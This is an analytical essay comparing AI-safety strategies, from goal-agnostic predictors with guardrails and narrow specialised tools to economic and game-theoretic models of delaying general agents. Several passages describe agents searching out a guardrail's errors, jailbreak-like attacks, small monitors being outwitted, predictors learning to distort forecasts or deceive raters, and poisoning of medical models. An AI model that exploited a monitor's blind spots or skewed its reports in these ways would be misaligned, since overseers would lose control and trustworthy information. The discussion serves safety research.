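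To show why both conditions matter, porby imagines a machine with a two-way switch. One setting runs InertBot, which does nothing, and the other runs DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcome. The machine has no unconditional preference, because its behavior depends on the switch, but one of its two settings is catastrophic. A large language model is more like a machine whose switch has 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which runs DevilBot. The prompt sets the switch, and ordinary prompts don't set it anywhere near that position.

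A goal-agnostic model can play excellent chess, and while it plays it behaves as if it preferred some positions to others. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* distinguishes this goal-seeking in a model's output from goals that the model itself has learned to value. Two systems that win the same games can behave very differently outside chess. A predictor that imitates a superhuman player was also trained on a wide range of other behaviour, and nothing in that training teaches it to win by any means. A machine with unlimited computing power that searched for whatever actions made losing least likely would have no reason to limit itself to moves on the board.

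If porby is right, such a model would also have no reason to disguise its inner workings, so researchers would have a better chance of understanding them.

This is a good account of how a predictor can serve an agent without becoming one, but the argument from counting the switch's positions applies only to accidents. Users choose prompts to get results, and a scaffold that tries thousands of inputs and keeps the best is searching through the positions. porby expects people to avoid ruthless optimisation because a strong optimiser with a badly written goal does something its owner didn't want, and weaker versions make that obvious early on. That seems right for the warehouse, whose customers would complain within hours. It is less convincing when the harm falls on other people, as with a trading program that makes its owner rich by rigging the market.

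porby puts the chance at about 70% that some roughly goal-agnostic designs can deliver strongly superhuman abilities in a usable form, and that the industry will tend to use them because they are more useful. Even this optimistic estimate leaves a 30% chance that such designs don't exist or that the industry prefers something else.

### Building the agent on purpose

Bengio no longer sees the ease of turning predictors into agents as a problem to avoid. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had focused a lot on predictors without agency and could have communicated the idea better. LawZero plans to build a guardrail for other companies' agents first, and then an agent of its own from the same kind of predictor. The agent would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, much as the warehouse scaffold does when it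 uses the right-hand column.

The main difficulty is that a strong policy, the part of an agent that chooses actions, can search for the guardrail's mistakes. A guardrail that wrongly approved one harmful action in 10,000 would be excellent against an agent that occasionally proposed something harmful by accident. But if a policy tried 20,000 harmful actions, and the errors were independent, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one got through. A policy that learned from earlier rejections might need far fewer attempts. Bengio compares this to jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot past its safety training, and calls a completely adversarial contest "hopeless" because no guardrail will ever be perfect.

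Search can exploit a predictor's errors even when nothing in the system is adversarial. If 1,000 actions each have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by five percentage points in either direction, the highest estimate will be about 66%. The scaffold will choose that action only because the predictor overrated it. If the score also covers safety, the scaffold will tend to favour actions whose harm the predictor has underestimated.

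LawZero's guarantee against overconfidence covers only the queries that the Predictor usually gets. A search for the highest score would weaken this guarantee, because it would give the Predictor unusual queries more often.

Bengio proposes two remedies in his 80,000 Hours interview. One is for the predictor to estimate its uncertainty about each answer and reject queries where the uncertainty is too high. Suppose the limit on the chance of harm is 1%. If the predictor estimates 0.4%, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 0.8%, the action can go ahead. If it estimates 0.3% but the range runs up to 6%, the system rejects the action, although the estimate is lower. This should stop many errors, but not those where the range is narrow and wrong, and an intensive search would then concentrate on those errors.

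The other remedy is to train the policy and the guardrail together, as one neural network that answers different kinds of question. Its developers could keep the policy from optimising hard wherever the guardrail is uncertain. This has the substantial advantage that the policy would no longer be trained against a fixed guardrail, which it could learn to beat. The disadvantage is that the policy and the guardrail would share the same gaps in knowledge. If the network has never learned that two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, it may recommend storing them together and then approve its own recommendation.

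A separate guardrail might catch that error, but Bengio thinks the monitors companies use now have worse problems. A small monitor may be less intelligent than the agent it watches, so the agent can find a loophole. A full-sized language model may be intelligent enough, but nobody can be sure it is honest.

### What LawZero has proved about agents

LawZero's theorem covers the Predictor but not an agent built on top of it. Before the theorem was published, Bengio said in the interview that the same kind of mathematics can protect the agentic version too. He said the chance that it achieves a "challenging and harmful" goal would be exponentially small. A goal is "challenging", roughly, if a randomly initialised network could achieve it only with incredible luck. The July paper contains no such result, and Bengio and colleagues leave safety cases for agents to future work.

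The proof may not carry over easily. The rules for training the Predictor forbid rewarding it for the actual or predicted consequences of its answers. But a policy has to favour some actions over others because of their predicted consequences. If one network does both jobs, somebody has to show that training it to choose actions does not also teach it to distort its estimates of harm. That may be possible, for instance if the policy only learns to reproduce choices that the scaffold has already calculated from honest answers, but so far this is only a proposal.

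### Tools and live feedback

A useful agent has to look things up, run code and operate other software. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold do this under fairly strict conditions. Each use of a tool must make the answer to the current query more accurate, and the Predictor may receive the result only as information to take into account. New documents must go through contextualization first. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its measure of success must be better predictions, not better results in the world.

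Under these conditions, the warehouse scaffold could check the weather before it asked about deliveries. Its developers could also record that a storm delayed the vans and use that record in a later training run. But they could not reward the Predictor for forecasts that were followed by fewer late orders. If they did, the Predictor might learn to give forecasts that get orders delivered on time, whether or not the forecasts are true. For example, it could exaggerate the risk of a storm so that the managers sent the vans out early.

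Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training the Predictor through live interaction, with feedback on the results, falls outside the setting they analyse and brings back the pressure towards hidden goals that they designed it to remove. Competition makes this a serious weakness, because customers will want an agent that learns from its mistakes within a day. An inspector who read only the scaffold's code would miss the switch to live training, since that code could stay the same. The inspector would need to see how the developers had trained the model.

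Guardrails are also harder to apply to agents than to question-answering systems. Withholding an answer usually leaves things as they were, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a warehouse's stock may leave half of it outside. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs a cautious fallback action for such cases, which its designers would have to work out for each job.

### Where the goals end up

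The idea of a component without goals is fairly sound. A scaffold does not change the Predictor's weights, so if training produced no goals, ordinary use shouldn't create any. Developers could still create them by training the Predictor on results.

The claim that a whole system has no goals is much harder to defend. A physicist who asks for a calculation, checks it and decides what to do next is using a system without goals. But a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it is in practice part of an agent, even if the software never acts by itself.

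For people who want AI to act, this approach can at best offer an agent whose goals they can read. That is better than an agent whose goals are somewhere in its weights, because people can find and correct omissions. But the warehouse managers could read their goal and still forgot the customers, and anyone with access to the scaffold could replace the goal with a worse one. People also can't tell from a readable goal which of the predictor's errors a search will find. LawZero could start to measure that before it has a proof, by having strong agents attack an early version of the guardrail and counting how often they get through.

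## Catastrophic risks that narrow systems still carry

If every developer agreed never to build general agents, people would still have specialised systems, many of them superhuman in their own fields. The Transformer article *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that skill in a single dangerous field, such as biology or hacking, is enough for a disaster. It makes an exception for loss of control, which it says depends on general AI. If that is right, giving up general agents would do a lot to prevent loss of control but much less to prevent misuse or concentration of power.

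### Biological design tools

A chatbot receives requests in ordinary language, so its developer can train it to recognise and refuse a request for help with a weapon. A biological design model mostly works with protein or DNA sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that such a model cannot detect its user's intent or refuse a request. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may both want to know which mutations would help a virus evade immunity, and the model gives them the same answer. The safeguards therefore have to be outside the model, for example in rules about who can use it.

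Most tools lack such safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British one, assessed 57 leading tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 as a high concern and thought another 15 needed individual follow-up. Eight of the 13 were fully open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Developers don't seem to have been more careful with the riskier tools, since Chan and colleagues report no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people can get it. Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it.

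In one well-known demonstration, researchers took a drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules and had it search for them instead. Within hours, it generated tens of thousands of candidates, some of them new. The experiment showed how easily someone can misuse a design tool, but the researchers did not synthesize any of the molecules, so it did not show how many would be toxic.

Biological tools have also improved quickly. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded that no available tool could design a completely new virus and that any harm from AI-designed toxins would probably stay local (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). By September, researchers had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked. A later analysis found that the genomes were still fairly close to known ones. Chan and colleagues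 know of no published case of a new human pathogen designed with AI and shown to work. A pandemic virus would also have to spread between people and make them seriously ill, and designing one is much harder than designing a virus that merely functions. The trend is worrying, but there is no public evidence that a design tool can produce a pandemic by itself.

### Novices in a laboratory

An attacker also has to do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with this work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble parts of laboratory work with viruses. A random half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the usual filters against dangerous requests.

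Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. After combining all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that a chatbot makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

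This is the best public evidence about hands-on work, but it is not very precise. So few people finished that two more successes in the chatbot group would have put it ahead. If chatbots had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

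Most importantly, the trial tested general chatbots rather than design tools. It therefore provides little evidence of how much a specialised model could help a trained biologist, who can already do the laboratory work and may lack only the design.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that general models can already guide a motivated user. AI probably now helps a lot with planning and analysis but less with lab work.

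### What general agents add to narrow tools

Biological design tools are hard to use because choosing the right tool, preparing its inputs and interpreting its technical outputs takes expertise in both biology and computing, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. A general agent could do much of this for a novice. It could also help experts design something more harmful by combining several tools. In June 2026 RAND published tests of seven leading agents on choosing and operating biological tools. The Forum reads the results as showing that agents can already manage the first steps.

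Part of the danger from narrow tools therefore depends on general agents. Without such agents, fewer people could misuse the tools, which is a reason to hold back from building them. But a general chatbot that takes no actions can also explain how to use a tool, so getting the full benefit would require giving up general assistants too, which neither Aguirre nor LawZero proposes.

### Automated hacking

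Hacking requires nothing like laboratory work. An attacker can test an attack on a copy of the target's software, see at once whether it works, and repeat it almost for free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers increasingly find attackers, some linked to governments, using their models, although how much the AI contributed is rarely clear. Developers' monitoring does not cover attackers who run an open model on their own computers.

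Specialisation could make hacking much cheaper. On one benchmark, Microsoft's cybersecurity model cost under 2% as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker with a comparable model could make about 50 times as many attempts for the same money. Defenders could use such models to find and fix flaws first, which makes a ban unattractive. But defenders, unlike attackers, have to make sure that an AI tool won't break systems such as a hospital's before they rely on it.

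Transformer's exception for loss of control is slightly too broad, because a narrow system can also be an agent. In 1988 a student released a program that did little except copy itself between computers. It spread much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of machines. A modern hacking agent that could find new flaws as it spread would be far harder to remove. It would still lack knowledge of politics or factories, so people would have a much better chance of stopping it than of stopping a general agent with the same hacking skills.

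### Who the tools work for

An AI tool that does exactly what its owner wants can still cause harm if the owner has bad aims. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, observes that power is still fairly widely spread, with over two billion people living in electoral democracies and no company earning as much as 1% of world GDP. One reason is that rulers and companies need other people's work, and AI could reduce that need.

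In the openly speculative 2021 essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers which dangers would remain if AI were neither general nor an agent. Ngo expects automation to make most human skills less valuable, but doesn't think inequality alone would be disastrous, because poorer citizens could still vote to share the wealth. Ngo is more worried that AI could do the work of keeping people under control. The more of that work a regime can automate, the fewer supporters it needs, and in the extreme case one dictator could rule indefinitely.

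Ngo also thinks narrow AI may become very good at manipulation, because developers can collect plenty of data on what persuades people, the task requires little knowledge of the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly. Ngo expects politicians to act quickly against tools that target them personally, but propaganda aimed at the public would be harder to stop. This part of the argument is much weaker if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI won't become much more persuasive than trained people.

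Ngo's essay originally criticized Paul Christiano's description of a future in which AI gradually steers society towards whatever is easy to measure. Police departments, for example, might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. Ngo objected that a narrow system couldn't do this for long. To hide the real crime rate from surveys and overcome everyone who complained, an AI would need broad knowledge and long-term plans.

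Christiano replied that he had never meant to limit the story to narrow or non-agentic systems. The systems he had in mind understand the world and pursue goals in it. He accepted that non-agentic AI is not the worry if "agentic" covers everything that steers the future. Ngo no longer fully endorsed the criticism and removed it from another version of the essay.

Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about how training carries over to longer tasks. Ngo thought that a model trained to follow instructions would probably keep trying to follow them, since for most of its training it couldn't fool anyone. Christiano thought it might just as naturally learn to do whatever people would rate highly, including deceiving them. This disagreement is mainly about general systems.

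In the same exchange, Ngo suggested that Facebook's newsfeed steers society towards polarisation in a weak sense. Christiano answered that it does so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards toast, because a better newsfeed wouldn't necessarily polarise people more. But he thought steering was closer to what happens in A/B testing, where a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the one with the best results. A company that did this on a large enough scale could push society in a particular direction using tools that have no goals. LawZero's ban on selecting predictors by their effects would prevent this, but most companies have no such rule.

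### Whether obedient tools are better than agents

Tools will probably concentrate power less than agents, mainly because using them takes more people. A government that uses AI to sort intercepted messages still needs officials to read the results and police to make arrests, and any of them can refuse or talk to a journalist. Agents could replace many of these people. Specialised systems can also be cheap enough for universities and small companies to build, so more organisations could own good ones.

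Narrow tools protect against tyranny only while people still operate them, and a ruler can connect the tools with ordinary software and remove the officials one at a time. Tools also lack a safeguard that an agent might provide. An agent with good values might refuse to help with a coup, while a face-recognition system would identify protesters for anyone. It would not be safe to count on the agent's refusal, however, since whoever trains it can train it to obey.

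### Accidents and dependence

Narrow systems can also fail without anyone attacking or misusing them. Ngo considered the risk of a serious bug in a single AI system managing the internet or the electricity grid, but expected ordinary precautions and public distrust of AI to deal with it. A reader was less confident and pointed to the stock market. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. Regulators brought in new rules, but another flash crash followed in August 2015. Markets recovered both times, but a loss of electricity at a hospital might do permanent harm.

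Sabotage could be harder to notice than a bug. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which replacing as little as 0.001% of medical language models' training text with misinformation led to more harmful answers. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, so an operator who relied on them would have missed the problem.

In the military, a narrow system could be dangerous even if it worked perfectly. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. If one country developed AI that could reliably find nuclear-armed submarines, its rival might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. False alarms are another danger, even when a system is narrow and has no goals. In 1983 a Soviet warning system of this kind reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that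 it was wrong. This depended on his having the time and the confidence to doubt the warning. Faster weapons would leave officers less time to do so, and more trusted software would make them less confident in their own judgment.

### Comparing the alternatives

The table gives rough judgements of how each alternative would change the risks, compared with building general agents.

| Alternative | Loss of control | Misuse | Concentration of power |
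|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems | Much reduced, though a narrow hacking agent could still get away from its operator | Reduced among novices, largely unchanged among experts, and possibly raised if developers publish stronger tools | Somewhat reduced while the work still needs many people |
| General predictor without goals | Reduced if the training works, but the risk returns if someone uses the predictor to build an agent | Reduced while the owner controls access and filters questions, but not if someone steals the weights | Unchanged, or possibly raised if one owner has by far the best predictor |
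| Systems with safety proofs | Reduced for behaviour that the specification covers | Reduced for attacks that the specification covers, such as break-ins to verified software | Unchanged, or possibly raised if one authority decides which programs computers may run |

LawZero's theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, so the entry for misuse of the predictor depends entirely on the security and filters that the predictor's owner puts in place. The last entry for proofs is there because Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for chips that run only approved code would give enormous influence to whoever approves the code.

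### The case for ordinary regulation

Advocates of narrow AI can reply that governments already know how to deal with most of these risks. A specialised system has a stated purpose, so a regulator can test whether it is safe for that purpose, as regulators do with medical devices and aircraft. Nobody can test a general agent on everything it might do. The argument is strong for tools that hospitals, airlines and power companies use, because those organisations need a licence and have a lot to lose.

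Biological design is a harder case. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a US policy of 5 November under which anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check both customers and orders. Checking at the point where a digital design becomes physical DNA is sensible, because the check applies whether a person, a narrow tool or a general agent produced the design. But the policy doesn't bind buyers without federal funding, and its duties don't necessarily extend to the developers of design tools. A separate policy from July restricts dangerous experiments but generally allows purely computational research, including work on the models themselves.

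Hacking tools don't have even that physical checkpoint, because someone who downloads one needs no supplier or laboratory to use it. By the time a regulator learns of an attack, other people may have copies of the tool. The best opportunity to prevent misuse is therefore before the developer publishes the weights, but the United States has no broad federal law governing the decision to publish.

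## The economic and human cost of staying with tools

Cures would come later with tools than with general agents, as Aguirre concedes, and people would die waiting for them. Delayed growth would also leave everyone poorer in the meantime. But waiting may lower the chance of catastrophe. Researchers have estimated both the costs and the benefits of waiting, and their results depend heavily on a few assumptions.

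### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Tobias Sytsma, RAND, 2025) compares two extreme versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, it can also replace them, and companies can add AI workers and researchers by buying more computers.

Output in both worlds depends on capital, labour and technology:

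- **Tool World:** Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65
- **Agent World:** Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people whose work each agent can do. H grows by less than 1% a year, but N can grow as fast as companies can pay for computing. The price of computing falls by 15% a year until it has dropped by 99%.

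Research improves technology, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. In Tool World, AI gives every human researcher a fixed boost. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, so the research workforce can grow far beyond the number of people.

Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a different combination of values drawn from wide ranges.

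| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Boost that tools give a human researcher | 10% to 90% | Early studies of AI at work |
| Share of GDP spent on computing for AI | 0.3% to 10% | Roughly 2025 spending, up to something like a war effort |
| Workers one agent can replace | 1 to 10 | Speculation |
| Researchers one agent can replace | 1 to 20 | Speculation |
| Agents that one unit of computing can run | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Rough estimates of the brain's computing power |
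| First year in which agents can multiply faster than their hardware | 2026 to 2030 | Forecasts by people in the field |

The results strongly favour agents:

| Scenario | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and ended up about 3.6 times larger. The gap usually took 10 to 15 years to open. The gap's size depended most on how many agents a unit of computing could run and how much society invested in computing. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year, when agents were scarce and not much better than people.

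Where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. By 2045, annual growth was more than 30 percentage points higher than in Tool World where agents made up at least 90% of that workforce.

### Why the average is so high

At 2.0% a year, an economy grows to 1.49 times its original size in 20 years, and at 5.8% it grows to 3.09 times. A steady gap of 3.8 points would therefore make the second economy about 2.1 times as large as the first, not 3.6 times. With the median gap of 2.6 points, it would be only about 1.7 times as large.

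A few runs with explosive growth account for much of the difference. If nine out of ten runs had a gap of 2.6 points and the tenth had a gap of 14.6, the average gap would be 3.8 and the median 2.6, as in Sytsma's results. Nine of the Agent Worlds would end up 1.7 times larger than their Tool Worlds, but the tenth would end up almost 15 times larger and pull the average up to 2.9. Sytsma's runs varied even more, and in some, Agent World finished several orders of magnitude richer. A ratio of 1.7 therefore describes a typical run better than 3.6 does.

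The direction of the result also follows largely from the definitions, as Sytsma acknowledges. The number of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. Sytsma assumes that agents can replace people perfectly, that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or unrest, and that developers have solved alignment. He therefore presents Agent World as an upper bound. Studies of current AI mostly find that it complements workers, which is closer to Tool World.

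Tool World, on the other hand, seems too pessimistic. Its tools give researchers a one-time boost and don't directly help anyone else, so two decades of AI add only 3% to GDP. The economist Daron Acemoglu has made a similarly low estimate for AI in general, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with general tools that can do a physicist's day of calculation for a few dollars. An economy in which people direct such tools would probably do better than Sytsma's Tool World, though relying on people would still slow it down.

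### How much risk growth can justify

Sytsma estimates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the output lost through 2045, depending on how much the person deciding dislikes risk. This is small next to the value that governments place on lives.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) starts from US agencies' valuation of a life at roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about 1.2 times annual GDP per person. Combined with Sytsma's estimates, this implies that Tool World would be worth its economic cost if it lowered everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 to 2.4 percentage points. If the growth gap continues after 2045, Sytsma's figures rise to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP, and the reduction needed rises to 2 to 6.5 points.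 These conversions are rough, but many people who worry about AI put the risk well above these thresholds.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. How much risk is acceptable depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, and on whether the AI also lengthens lives.

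| Benefit of each doubling of income | Acceptable risk for faster growth alone | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last doubling | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed limit however much people consume, so even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%. The model sets no such limit on the benefit of longer life, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

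The best argument against staying with tools is medical. A world that is already fairly rich should not take a large risk just to become much richer, but people might reasonably take one to avoid dying of cancer or old age.

Jones's calculation compares using the AI with never using it. If people could have the same benefits later at lower risk, they should accept much less risk now. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered.

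### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so delaying it isn't safe either.

Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. If the alternative were never to have superintelligence, people who wanted only to live as long as possible should accept up to a 97% risk of dying from it, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

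When waiting is possible, the best delay depends on the starting risk and on how fast safety research reduces it. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. If research makes no progress, waiting usually leads to more deaths without reducing the risk. If progress is very fast, the best delay is also short, because the work is soon done.

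### A ten-year wait

Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and success would let people live 1,400 years. How far would the risk have to fall to justify waiting ten years?

On the first view, only people alive now count. Launching today would give each of them an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so about 22% would die during the wait. Even if the risk then fell to zero, the average would be only about 1,099 years, so on this view no reduction in risk could justify waiting.

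But that death rate is far too high for the next ten years. People may have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come towards the end of that time. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in a decade, or roughly 8% of the world's population. The average person would live about 9.6 years during the wait and have a 92% chance of reaching the launch. If p is the risk at that point, waiting breaks even when

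9.6 + 0.92 × 1,400 × (1 − p) = 1,120.

This gives p = 13.8%. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 6 percentage points, which requires safety research to reduce the risk by just under 4% a year.

Bostrom's recommended delay also depends heavily on the death rate. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, replacing his 2.5% annual death rate with 0.8% lengthens the delay from eight months to roughly ten years.

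Someone who counts future generations should accept a ten-year wait for a much smaller reduction in the risk of catastrophe than someone who counts only people alive today. If humanity could flourish for a million years after a successful launch of general AI, waiting would give up ten of those years to lower the chance of losing all of them.

| Whose lives count | Risk after ten years must be below | Reduction needed |
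|---|---|---|
| People alive now, with Bostrom's death rate | No reduction is enough | – |
| People alive now, with today's death rate | 13.8% | 6.2 points |
| People alive now and all future people, with equal total weight for each group | 17.0% | 3.0 points |
| A million years of future generations | 19.9992% | 0.0008 points |
| The same, with a 0.1% chance each year that something else ends humanity | 19.2% | 0.8 points |

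The last row shows why even someone who cares mostly about the distant future shouldn't wait forever. A pandemic or war could end humanity while it waits for safer AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs such dangers against the risk of launching. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than that year's other dangers would lower it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and found that selfish people should accept even more risk.

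Jones's results are consistent with the table because his model compares using AI with refusing it permanently, while the table compares launching now with launching later. In his model, if AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to future generations raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because every future generation would live shorter lives without AI. When the choice is between launching now and launching in ten years, nearly all future people get the longer lives either way, so their interests favour the safer launch.

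Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his analysis. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that judging which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still objects to the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

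### What a delay really costs

People who favour waiting often say that it only postpones the benefits. This is mostly right for the economy as a whole. If society adopts agents ten years late, it loses ten years of extra output but can still become just as rich.

Sytsma estimates that if agents became able to multiply themselves one year sooner, the gain would be worth about 60% of annual GDP. That figure overstates what a year's delay would cost, because it is based on all of Agent World's growth arriving a year earlier, including growth that would happen without agents. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would account for roughly a third of the estimate.

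People who die during a delay, however, lose the benefits completely. Old and sick people have the most to lose by waiting, so Bostrom argues that a society that prioritizes the worst-off should wait less. A ten-year delay would move every cure back by ten years, even if new medicines needed years of trials and launching today would save few people soon. If trials take five years, the people who lose out are those who would die between the fifth year and the fifteenth.

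A better reply is that tools can also find cures. If agents would produce a cancer drug in 2036 and tools would produce it in 2040, the harm from relying on tools is four years of preventable deaths, not all the deaths until society builds agents. Since trials take much of the time, the gap could be fairly small for some drugs. Tools that prevented deaths during the wait would also make waiting less harmful. If they cut the death rate by a quarter, the reduction in risk needed in the ten-year example would fall from 6.2 points to 4.4. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify much longer waits.

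The result also depends heavily on the assumption that lives would last 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, a person facing the same 20% risk would do slightly better to wait ten years, even if the risk never fell, because they would live most of those ten years before facing it. But people who are impatient and expect a much better life after the launch should wait less. When Bostrom makes life afterwards twice as good and discounts the future by 3% a year, his recommended wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year drops from eight months to zero.

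The most serious objection to staying with tools for now is that the delay might improve safety very little. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the actual system to study. He advises moving quickly to general AI and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. A pause that comes too early might use up people's patience. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during it, making progress more explosive when it ends. The pause could also turn into an unintended permanent ban.

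A weakness of Bostrom's plan is that it treats the launch as the dangerous moment. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during testing, and a much more capable system might do serious harm during the pause meant to make it safe. Research on weaker systems may be slower, but mistakes with them are easier to survive.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) suggests that even a short delay could be valuable if developers use it well. In Gan's scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and put the rest into safety.

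This plan lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 8% with a delay of no more than a year. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. The 75% is an example from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. Gan's result also depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If the research is productive enough, a company can get most of the protection in months and has less reason to wait ten years. If it is very unproductive, even ten years of research might not reduce the risk enough to justify the deaths.

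Governments could also spend more on safety now. Jones estimates that, on average across his simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is about 8% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight. In about a third of the simulations, the best amount is zero, mostly because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

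## Whether companies and states would hold back

Several companies and governments choose separately when to build superintelligence, and each has to guess what the others will do. Bostrom and Jones instead look for the best time to build it as if one person could choose. A company could believe that everyone would be better off with tools and still build agents, because if it held back alone, its competitors would take its customers and most of the danger would remain.

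### A race between two companies

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that companies A and B compete for a market worth 10 units. If both sell tools, or both sell agents, they get 5 each. If only one sells agents, it gets 9 and the other gets 1, since customers prefer agents for the reasons Branwen gives. Each company would lose 20 units in a catastrophe. Both companies put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if only one of them builds agents and 15% if both do, because the first to build them creates most of the danger. Each company's expected loss is then 2 units if one builds agents and 3 if both do.

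| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| A races | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2, although each would get 5 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such dilemmas lead companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

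Other assumptions give other results:

| What changes | A's payoff if B holds back | A's payoff if B races | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hold back 5, race 7 | Hold back −1, race 2 | Both race |
| The chance of catastrophe is 30% with one racer and 45% with two | Hold back 5, race 3 | Hold back −5, race −4 | Each holds back only if it trusts the other to |
| Safe systems are good enough to keep 45% of the market against agents | Hold back 5, race 3.5 | Hold back 2.5, race 2 | Both hold back |
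| Racing brings an expected penalty of 4 | Hold back 5, race 3 | Hold back −1, race −2 | Both hold back |

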